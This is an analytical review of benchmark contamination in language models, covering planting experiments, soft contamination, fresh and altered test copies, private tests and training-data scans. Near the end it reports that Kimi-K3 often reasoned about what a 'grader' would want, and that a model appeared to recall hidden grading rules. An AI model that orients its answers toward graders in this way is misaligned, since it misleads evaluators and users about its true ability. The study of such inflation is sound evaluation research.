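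The error also depends on which items leak. On MMLU, it was 0.5 points when the heavily repeated items were easy for the clean model and 29.2 points, close to the maximum of 30, when they were hard. Either error is possible if we know only that 30% of a test leaked.

Suppose model B has a clean score of 84 on one dataset, model A's true score is 83, and a random 30% of the items leaked to A alone. If $m$ is 0.46, A's score rises to 85.3 and it wins on that dataset. If $m$ is 0.13, A's score rises to 83.7 and it still loses. If even one of A's wins came from a leak like this, correcting it would leave A's overall lead short of statistical significance.

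### Copies, model size and forgetting

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, planted questions from seven multiple-choice datasets and kept 10,000 others out as a control. They trained models on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the "Chinchilla" study recommended for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of computation. These are the percentages of questions that each model answered correctly:

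| Parameters | Training tokens | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Planting four copies of each test question corrected about 10% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 32% of the largest model's. These gains apply only to the planted questions. If 30% of a dataset had leaked four times, the largest model's score on the whole dataset would have risen by about 4.7 points.

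Planted test items raise scores more in larger models and less in models trained on more data. When Bordt and colleagues trained every model on the same 7 billion tokens, planting four copies of each item added 5 points to the smallest model's score and 20 to the largest's. When they trained the smallest model on more data, twelve copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio but produced no measurable gain at 15 times the ratio. The *Hubble* models show the same dilution, with weaker memory of planted text after 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion.

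Dilution works through forgetting, in which training on new text overwrites the effect of old text. Bordt and colleagues planted questions during one early stretch of training and then continued with clean data. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of new text, even questions planted 144 times gave the model no advantage. Forgetting stalled when they kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, so it seems to require text the model hasn't seen before.

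Something similar happened in OLMo-7B, a real open model, when researchers added four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Scores on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy were back to normal, while HellaSwag and PIQA scores were still inflated by about 2 points.

Weight decay, a standard training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, explains part of this. With learning rate $\gamma_i$ at step $i$ and a decay setting $\lambda$, the direct contribution of an update made at step $t_1$ shrinks by step $t_2$ to the fraction

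$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

Bordt and colleagues found that small models forgot even faster than this formula implies. They then applied the formula to training runs too expensive to repeat. It suggests that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first 10%.

That is less reassuring for very large models than it sounds, because it leaves 90% of Llama 3 405B's training unaccounted for. The comparison with heavily diluted small models also fits some large models better than others. Llama 3 70B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla ratio. For the 405B model, the same amount of text is less than twice the ratio. At twice the ratio, 12 copies still had a large effect on the smallest model.

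The effect of planted items also depends on when they appear in training. For *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models with the planted text confined to one part of the run. Items planted only in the first quarter left no trace in the final model, while items planted only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than items spread over the whole run. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions whose copies happened to be evenly spaced. The two results are compatible because *Hubble* put all the copies in one quarter, while Bordt and colleagues scattered copies at random and compared questions whose spacing differed by chance.

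For a finished model, a leak is therefore probably most dangerous in post-training, because little or no new text follows it. The ZebraLogic puzzles leaked at this stage, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. But a model can also remember test items from pre-training, as ERNIE did when it recited HumanEval almost completely.

### Answers, choices and full solutions

A leaked question inflates a score more if its answer leaks too, so a copy of the whole benchmark file is a bigger problem than a web page that quotes only the question. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) planted translation exercises in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They measured the effect in BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. When they planted source sentences with their translations,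 the larger model gained up to 30 points, 2.5 times as much as the smaller one. Planting only the sources or only the translations generally had smaller and less consistent effects.

The effect of planted items also depends on the form of the test. In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, but to recite a memorised solution it must get a long run of tokens right. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, including up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test, which solved almost none of the problems. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum.

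These models are so small that 100 copies of the MATH test, at about 1.4 million tokens each, make up 2% of the largest model's training data and a fifth of the smallest model's. An accidental leak on that scale is hard to imagine. The high scores vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

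They also found that memory of long solutions depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 99%, it recites a solution of any length at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it recites 15 tokens correctly 86% of the time and 400 tokens only 2% of the time. In the experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, so the temperature set in the harness can hide or reveal a leak.

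Later training can also change the effect of planted test items. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's official training split. Models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test became better at predicting its solutions, but those that had seen more became worse because fine-tuning overwrote some of what they had memorised.

The length of the answer seems to matter more than whether the model writes it or chooses it. PopQA questions have short factual answers, such as a name, and give no options. In the spiking study, Wei and colleagues found an error of 24.0 points on PopQA with 64 or more copies, against 13.1 on MMLU. Short answers are easy to memorise, and without options the model can't get a decent score by guessing, so there are more wrong answers for a leak to correct.

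### Soft contamination: new wording, same task

Spiesberger and colleagues found the soft contamination in Olmo 3's data by comparing meaning instead of wording. They converted 1% of the pre-training data, all of the post-training data and the test items into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For each pair of test item and training text, they calculated the cosine similarity, which is higher when the meanings are more similar. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, and smaller models trained on its judgements, to identify which of the closest pairs posed the same task.

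Similarity alone was not enough to identify a duplicate. Almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, and even above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were. Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate for over three-quarters of the CodeForces problems when they checked the 100 closest matches, but for only 28.4% when they checked the closest one. They found duplicates of MBPP problems in every stage of the training data and none for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries in which the model must pick the culprit from two suspects.

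To measure how such text affects a score, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a dataset and tested it on both halves. The training examples included step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested it on another benchmark from roughly the same field as each dataset: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

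| Training text | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, new stories with the same solution | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
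| MBPP, new wording and new solutions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

#### Is the gain inflation or learning?

The answer is different for each dataset. With exact copies of MBPP, nearly all of the gain was on the seen half, and HumanEval fell. That is what memorising answers looks like, and it is inflation. With reworded tasks and new solutions, both halves improved and HumanEval rose by almost 12 points, so the model had apparently become better at programming. (Small differences on MBPP mean little, because the unmodified model scored about 6 points higher on one half than on the other.)

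MuSR is the hardest case to interpret. The model improved as much on unseen mysteries as on seen ones, so the gain can't come from remembering particular cases. But it did no better on TrueDetective, which Spiesberger and colleagues take as a sign of "shallow generalization", meaning that it got better at MuSR's kind of puzzle but not at reasoning in general. They may be right, though TrueDetective is a much harder test, and a model could improve noticeably without scoring higher on it. The quality of the teacher also mattered. After training on exact copies, the score was 87.1 when Opus 4.5 wrote the solutions and 82.5 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

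For MuSR, then, the duplicates worked like training aimed at the benchmark. The model did get better at solving short murder mysteries of this design, but its score is inflated as a measure of reasoning, which is how developers usually present it.

The fine-tuning in these experiments was very concentrated, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried what they considered a realistic dose. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries. Olmo 3 scored 15.2 points higher on the seen half and 5.6 points higher on the unseen half than when it was trained on ordinary examples alone. Qwen3-8B scored 17.6 points higher on the seen half and 7.2 points lower on the unseen half. Each half has 125 items, so the standard error of each difference is about 6 points by the formula for a single row. The gains on seen items are larger than chance would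 explain, but the differences on unseen items could be noise.

The share of planted items in the fine-tuning set was probably unrealistic. Spiesberger and colleagues based it on an estimate for MBPP of four duplicates per test item in every 10,000 training examples. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that at most one in a million text segments is a duplicate, and they found no duplicates of MuSR at all. The experiment shows that 500 reworded items in a fine-tuning set can raise a score a lot, but not that this commonly happens by accident.

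Paraphrases in pre-training had much less effect in the one direct test. For *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens that included paraphrased MMLU questions, and the models didn't learn to answer the originals. Exact copies also transferred poorly to held-back questions, with accuracy improving slightly on PopQA and in some settings of HellaSwag and falling on WinoGrande. Unlike the MuSR experiment, *Hubble* included no worked solutions. It also scattered the paraphrases through pre-training, while Spiesberger and colleagues made several passes over a small set at the end. Nobody has yet tested the effect of these differences one at a time.

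### Taking the overlap out

The opposite experiment is to remove test items from the training data and train again. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, started with DCLM, a public collection of 630 million web documents. They deleted every document that shared 13 consecutive words with an item from any of 12 benchmarks, which removed 0.13% of the collection. They then trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens of what was left. It averaged 58.77% on seven tests, compared with 58.26% for one trained on the original collection. Repeated training runs differ by about that much, so the deletion had no visible effect.

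This result is reassuring about DCLM, but it doesn't show that leaks are harmless. Only 161 of the 36,934 items in those seven tests, or 0.4%, overlapped with the collection. Even if every correct answer to those items had come from memory, the share of correct answers would have been at most 0.4 percentage points too high, which is too little for the experiment to detect. A search for 13 matching words also misses paraphrases, so any paraphrased test items would have stayed in the collection.

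Kim and colleagues ran the deletion to check another, more important finding. They had selected the 20% of documents whose word frequencies were closest to those of the seven tests. A model trained on these documents scored 4.1 points higher than one trained on a random sample, while its average on four other tests hardly changed. After they deleted the overlapping documents and repeated the selection, the advantage was still 3.4 points. A developer can therefore gain more by choosing text that resembles a test than it would lose by removing the few leaked items from a fairly clean collection.

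### What carries over to the largest models

Large models have more capacity to memorise, but they also train on far more text. Bordt and colleagues found that OLMo-7B, which has about 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B, needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same proportion of the planted test items. If this pattern continues, which is a big extrapolation from two models, a very large model would forget a similar proportion to a small one trained with the same number of tokens per parameter.

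Strong models also gain less from leaked test items. If 30% of a test leaks to a model with a true score of 90, recalling those items perfectly adds only 3 points. But the leading models are often less than 3 points apart, so a gain of that size can still change which one ranks first.

The evidence from large models is indirect. Bordt and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers estimated that contamination may have added up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag, while GPT-4's developers concluded that it had very little effect overall. These estimates compare test questions that overlap with the training data with questions that don't, and the two groups may differ in difficulty. Experiments with planted items avoid this problem by choosing the items at random, but no one has published one on a leading model.

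A developer could run a planting experiment without training a second model. It would write new test questions, hold out a random subset, and plant the rest in a normal training run. The planted questions would vary in how often and how early they appear, and in whether they include answers. Some would be reworded, and some would appear only in post-training. Accuracy on the held-out questions would measure how well the model does without exposure. With 2,000 questions in each group and accuracy around 70%, a difference of about 3 points would be statistically significant.

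Such an experiment would add little to the cost of training. Bordt and colleagues needed about half a million tokens to plant 10,000 questions once. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes how to fit many such experiments into one training run, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues propose using the same planted questions to help correct published scores, a method they call "spiking". A developer would use the questions to learn how the model's predictions look on memorised text, then estimate which items in other tests had leaked. Ten planted examples were enough to set up the simplest version. A version that also estimates how the model would have answered without the leak reduced the error on MMLU with heavy leakage from 13.1 points to 1.8. When the leaked items were all hard ones, it only reduced the error from 29.2 points to 15.4.

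If single copies and paraphrases of test items raised a leading model's score by less than a point, most accidental leaks could not reverse even a two-point gap, which would support the ranking and repair views. If they raised it by several points, a developer's assurance that it had filtered out exact copies would be little reason to trust the score, as supporters of the distrust view already suspect.

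## Whether results hold on fresh or altered copies of the tests

Researchers can plant test items only in models they train themselves. To check a finished model whose training data are secret, they can write a fresh copy of a test, with items that no model has seen and that match the originals in content and difficulty. They run the same models on both versions, then check how far each model's score falls and whether their ranking changes.

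### Telling inflation from added difficulty

A model gains nothing from exposure on a fresh copy, and its developer has had no chance to pick the version or prompt that happens to do best on it. But the new items may be harder or easier than the old ones, which changes the model's true score from $q_i$ to some other value $q_i'$. The drop from the old test to the new one is therefore

$$s_i - s_i' = (q_i - q_i') + e_i + c_i + (\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_i')$$

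Apart from noise, this equals the inflation only if the two versions are equally hard for that model.

Testing several models on a fresh copy of a test helps distinguish inflated original scores from harder new items. Suppose model A falls from 86% to 78% on the fresh copy and model B falls from 84% to 80%. Harder items should lower both scores by similar amounts, so A's extra four-point drop suggests that its original score was more inflated.

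This reasoning works best when the two models start close together, because the same added difficulty costs some models more points than others. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, illustrate this with a simple model. The difficulty $\tau$ of the test items follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a model with skill $s$ solves an item with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected score on the whole test is then

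$$\Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

If the new items are harder on average but equally varied, the number inside the brackets falls by the same amount for every model, so a model near 100% loses far fewer points than one in the middle of the scale.

Their own data fit this well. On a new version of CIFAR-10, a test of recognising small images, the best model fell by 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the weakest fell by 12.5, from 85.6% to 73.1%. On the scale inside the brackets, both fell by about 0.45. So two models can have the same exposure even when their drops differ by almost ten points.

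### ImageNet and Kaggle

Recht and colleagues tested whether a decade of tuning models on the same public test images had made the scores misleading. They collected new images the way the original teams had. For ImageNet, they took photos uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and paid crowdworkers to pick out the ones that matched each label. The final test sets had 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

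Every model did worse on the new images. Scores fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, which the researchers compare to losing about five years of progress, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the order hardly changed. A straight line predicted the new ImageNet scores closely from the old ones:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

A one-point lead on the old test became a lead of about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, it became 1.7 points. If researchers had mostly been fitting their models to the old test images, the later models' leads over earlier ones should have shrunk.

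The researchers blame the drop mainly on harder images. They built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photos, all with correct labels, that differed in how often crowdworkers had picked the images. Scores were 2.1 points above the original level on the set with the most often picked images and 11.8 points below it on the set used for the main results. This explanation is incomplete, because workers picked the images in the main set about as often as the original ones (73% of the time against 71%). The experiment also cannot rule out that years of tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, though either cause would leave the ranking unchanged.

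The order was less stable at the top. The best model on the old ImageNet test, at 82.9%, came third on the new one, and the fourth-best, at 82.5%, came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new test after rounding, so which one ranked higher was a matter of luck.

Competitions on the site Kaggle avoid the problem of added difficulty. The organisers randomly divide each test set into two parts. Entrants see their score on the public part after each submission, but scores on the private part determine the winner at the end. Because the split is random, the two parts should be equally hard, so any systematic gap between the scores is a sign of overfitting to the public part.

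*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private test scores across 120 competitions. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores were nearly equal across the entries as a whole. The exception had a public/private split that wasn't properly random. Two more competitions showed large gaps among their best entries, but one had only 90 public test items and the other had data from just seven people. In the rest, the best entries usually overfit by less than one percentage point. That is small for most purposes, but it could still change the ranking of two models half a point apart.

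Later accounts of Kaggle draw different lessons. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that both ImageNet and Kaggle rankings held up surprisingly well. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that entrants can easily overfit a public leaderboard, and illustrates this with the competitions that had the largest gaps. Those examples show that serious overfitting happens, but they can't show how often it happens because they were selected as the worst cases.

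Both results have a more basic limitation when applied to language models. The ImageNet models learned from a fixed training set that didn't contain the test images, and Kaggle's entrants never received the answers to the test items. These studies therefore show that rankings can survive years of inflation from selection, $c_i$, but they provide little evidence about inflation from exposure, $e_i$, which is the main worry when developers train on web data.

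### GSM1k: a fresh copy for language models

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the ImageNet idea to GSM8K. Human writers each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a given number of steps, without help from any language model. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the answers differed. The team kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts as a new test called GSM1k, choosing problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

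They checked its difficulty in three more ways:

- Fourteen people had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. They solved 4.07 on average from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- Nineteen people tried to spot the one GSM1k problem among five. They were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K's release, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both.

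None of these checks is very sensitive. Fourteen people are too few to reveal a small difference in difficulty, and language models that old can solve hardly any problems of this kind. But all three checks point the same way, and an unnoticed difference in difficulty should also have lowered the scores of the models that did equally well on both tests.

The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. With tests of this size, the standard error of a drop is roughly 1.6 points for a model that scores around 80%, so an 8-point drop is too large to be luck. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models, whatever their size, did worse on GSM1k. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the developers of those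 models had aimed for a high GSM8K score.

Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems (the squared rank correlation was 0.36). This is evidence that leaked items explain part of the drops. Since the correlation is far from perfect, there was probably also some benchmark-targeted training, which can raise a model's GSM8K score without raising the probability it assigns to the exact wording.

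The leading models' good result suggests that they can do the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the test was absent from their training data. A model that can solve 95% of such problems without having trained on them gains little from leaked items, so it could have trained on the whole test and still show almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues think something like this is likely, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they doubt that its developer kept the test out of only that model's training data.

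Differences between models' drops affect a ranking more than the average drop does. A model that loses 8 points on a fresh copy will fall behind any unaffected model that was less than 8 points below it. On ImageNet, by contrast, models with similar scores on the old images lost similar amounts.

### MaxxBench: changing a task that a model may know

Altering existing items takes less work than writing new ones. A model that repeats a memorised solution will then fail. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo used this method for MaxxBench, released in October 2026. They changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, for example by requiring lowercase file names, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Many coding agents scored much lower on the altered tasks.

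In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models, using the same harness for both versions:

| Percentage solved | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 75.8 | 83.8 |
| Altered tasks | 62.5 | 68.0 |
| Drop | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Each model had four tries at every original task and two at every altered one. Even if the repeated tries added no information, the standard error of each drop would be less than 7 points, and comparing scores on the same 89 tasks should make it smaller. Both drops are therefore probably real, but the 2.5-point difference between them could easily be noise. Kimi stayed ahead, although its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5. With only two models, this is weak evidence for the ranking view.

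It is hard to say how much of the drop comes from leaked items. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public software projects the tasks are based on. This rules out one common way for a model to have seen the answers. But Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026) has been available to download since 30 May, so a model still in training over the summer could have seen the tasks. Qin and colleagues found signs that Kimi-K3.1-Pro recalls hidden grading rules, but on a different benchmark.

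Training aimed at the benchmark could produce the same drop without any leak, because the model might learn habits that fit DeepSWE's usual requirements and fail when one of those requirements changes. Qin and colleagues lean towards this explanation for MaxxBench.

The altered tasks may simply be harder, in which case neither explanation is needed. A rule about lowercase file names adds a requirement that goes against what the surrounding code might suggest, so even a careful programmer who had never seen the original task could miss it. GSM1k's designers checked for added difficulty with human volunteers and old models, but the MaxxBench replication has no such control. Testing versions of one model that finished training before and after 30 May would help separate difficulty from exposure. If the later version's score fell much more on the altered tasks than the earlier one's, and the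 two did about equally well on new tasks, exposure would be the likely cause.

An altered task can also exaggerate how much memorisation inflated a model's score. Suppose a model would have solved both versions if it had never seen either, but it has memorised the original solution and repeats it on the altered task. It passes the original and fails the altered version, so its score drops even though memorisation added nothing to the original score. Repeating the old solution is a real weakness in a coding agent, but the drop doesn't measure how much the benchmark score was inflated.

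### Rewording and noise

Rewording leaves the correct answer unchanged and alters only how the question reads. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways. In the paraphrased version, it changed the wording. In the indirect version, it described the key person or thing instead of naming it. These are the percentages that six models answered correctly:

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
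|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |

The indirect questions lowered the average the most, from 61.5% to 54.5%, but all six models stayed in the same order. On the paraphrased questions, GPT-4o overtook Llama and DeepSeek-V3. This change in order is weak evidence, because GPT-4o may do better on questions in its own phrasing, and because the standard error of a single score is close to 5 points with about 100 questions.

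There are other reasons for caution. DeepSeek-R1 is a strong reasoning model, yet it scored 29.2%, barely above the 25% that guessing would give. A harness failure in reading its answers is a more likely cause than a lack of knowledge. Averaging the original scores by subject gives 66.0% instead of 61.5%, although both averages should describe the same answers. Law and ethics lost the most on the indirect questions, at 19.8 points each. Reddy M and Karmakar connect this to how much of the material is online, but questions in these subjects often depend on exact wording, so a rewrite could easily have made them harder or changed their meaning.

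In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores can rise when the question gets worse. One copy of a model passed a question to another copy to answer. In the clean condition, the first copy passed on everything. In the noisy conditions, one or more copies each deleted some useful information, reworded the rest and added irrelevant text. Several models did better in some noisy conditions than in the clean one, by varying amounts. The researchers suggest that the fragments together triggered recall of a test item the model had seen in training.

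That is possible, but the comparison is uneven because the clean condition always used one copy of the question, while the noisy condition could use several. Three rough versions may preserve a detail that a single copy loses. A fairer baseline would use three faithful versions. The experiment also used only 100 questions, so its result is a reason to investigate a model further rather than to lower its score.

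### Private and regularly renewed tests

Writing a fresh copy of a public test is a one-off check. Some organisations instead keep their test items secret, or replace them before they become too familiar. GSM1k's creators kept their problems private at first but promised to release them by June 2025. During that time they still had to send the problems to companies such as OpenAI and Google to test those companies' models, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked.

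FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, is a recent case of renewal. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for six models on the new version and the previous one:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
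| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |

Cognition made the new tasks harder on purpose, with stricter grading and reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average, so the drops in score don't measure how inflated the old scores were. In the table, SWE-2 fell from third to last on the new test, and the other five models kept their order.

The six models form 15 pairs. Seven pairs were within 3 points on the old version, and three of those changed order on the new one. None of the eight pairs further apart changed order. All three reversals involve SWE-2, so they aren't independent. SWE-2's developer may have aimed at the older kind of task, or the model may struggle with larger ones.

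Private tests can also disagree with public ones because they measure something else. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi-K3 scored about as well as the best models of its time on public coding tests but performed more like the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the company's biology tests. The model often reasoned about what a "grader" would want, even when nobody had mentioned one. Both findings look like the result of training for benchmarks, but the gap in scores could also arise because biology and coding are different abilities.

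Small private tests give noisy results. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents on private code licensed from real companies. The best agent succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, far below typical scores on public coding tests. But the test had only ten tasks, so the standard error could be as high as 15 points. Work on a company's billing system may also be harder than fixing an open-source library.

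Keeping a test private also doesn't stop selection from inflating the best scores. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), in discussing how to run contests, recounts that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition built on visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 unrelated entries all had a true score of 30%, the best of them would score about 48% by luck. The effect would be smaller for real entries, which resemble one another and differ in quality, but teams also learn from each score they see, which can add to the inflation.

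The strongest institutional support for the distrust view comes from OpenAI, which in February 2026 dropped SWE-bench Verified, a test it had helped create. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) cites leaked tasks and faulty tests, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Because some of the tests were faulty, lower scores on a replacement aren't necessarily proof of leakage. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a less drastic remedy, in which leaderboards would publish the results of leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the test. That would take much less work than writing new tasks, but the two scores can be compared fairly only if the clean items are about as hard as the rest.

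### When the order survives

A reader who only wants to rank models doesn't need to know how much of a drop comes from inflated scores on the original test and how much from the new version being harder, as long as both affect the models about equally.

That condition held well for ImageNet and Kaggle, where models couldn't learn the test answers. It didn't hold for GSM1k, because exposure differed between model families, and some models lost 8 points while others lost nothing. Reddy M and Karmakar also mention that scores fell and the ranking changed on MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU rebuilt to exclude leaked material.

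These results suggest that rankings are reliable when models' scores are far apart, but not when they are close. Exposure to test data often shifts models' relative scores by a few points, enough to reverse a small lead, and the leading ImageNet models changed places even without any exposure. A drop in score does not by itself prove contamination, because harder images alone can lower a model's score by more than ten points.

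### If eight of the 31 wins vanish

Suppose someone writes fresh copies of the 31 datasets on which A beat B, and A no longer leads on eight of them. If those eight are struck out, the tally falls from 31 to 16 to 23 to 16. The sign test gives

$$p = 2 \times \frac{1}{2^{39}} \sum_{k=23}^{39} \binom{39}{k} \approx 0.34$$

Two equally good models would produce a lead at least this large about a third of the time. If B won on all eight fresh copies and the reader counted them as wins for B, B would lead 24 to 23.

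But eight vanished wins don't prove that A's scores were inflated. On a 500-item dataset where A is truly better by two points and scores are around 85%, the standard error of the gap is about 2.3 points, so B will match or beat A on a fresh copy nearly one time in five. If all 31 wins were like this, about six would vanish by chance.

Checking only A's wins is also unfair to A, because some of B's wins would disappear too. If four of B's wins disappeared on fresh copies of the tests, the tally would be 23 to 12 and p would be 0.09.

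A fair check would therefore cover all 47 datasets or a random sample of them. A sample of 12 is more realistic, given the work that went into GSM1k, but it is too small to compare the models by counting wins again. If A kept its 66% share, it would win 8 to 4, and p would be 0.39. Comparing how far each model's score drops on the new versions makes better use of the data. With 500 items in each version, the average difference between A's drop and B's over 12 datasets has a standard error of about 0.9 points, if sampling noise is the only source of error. That is small enough to detect two points of extra inflation in A's scores.

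## Whether an outsider can tell which datasets leaked

Writing a fresh copy of even one dataset is a lot of work, so it helps to know in advance which of the 47 leaked. How well researchers can detect leaks depends mostly on their access. Anyone who has the training data can search it for test items. Anyone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each token can check whether they are unusually high for test items. Everyone else has to get the model to write something that it would be unlikely to produce unless it had been trained on the test.

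### Searching the training data

The usual method is to search for runs of words that appear in both a test item and a training document. GPT-3's developers made this check well known in 2020, partly because a bug had left some benchmark text in the training data despite their attempt to filter it out. By the time they noticed, retraining the model was too expensive, so they flagged test items that shared a run of up to 13 words with the training data and compared the model's accuracy on the unflagged items with its accuracy on the whole test. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, they flagged 29% of the items, and accuracy on the rest was 3 points lower than on the whole test. A much smaller model showed a similar drop, so they suspected that the flagged items were simply easier.

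Developers can also run the search before training and delete what they find. The technical report *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes how a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did this for a family of six open models. The team split each test item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage, and indexed every run of eight consecutive tokens. A program searched the training documents for these runs and extended each match token by token. It then scored the match, giving more weight to rare phrases and requiring a closer match for short items. The team deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher.

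The team scanned its data against 208 benchmarks. Matches appeared in at most 0.026% of the documents in any one collection, but the collections are so large that the team still removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches. MMLU accounted for 117,227 of the matches. If these were spread evenly over its roughly 14,000 questions, there would be about eight copies of each. The experiments with planted items suggest that eight copies can raise a score noticeably, although less so in models trained on as much text as these.

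The K2 Team deleted matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. Anyone who tests the models on another benchmark may therefore be using questions that the scan found but the team left in the training data. The team also acknowledges that its scan misses paraphrased and translated items. This soft contamination is more likely because about 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data are synthetic.

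Outsiders can repeat the K2 scan with other benchmarks or a better search because the team published its own training data and code and named the public collections it used.

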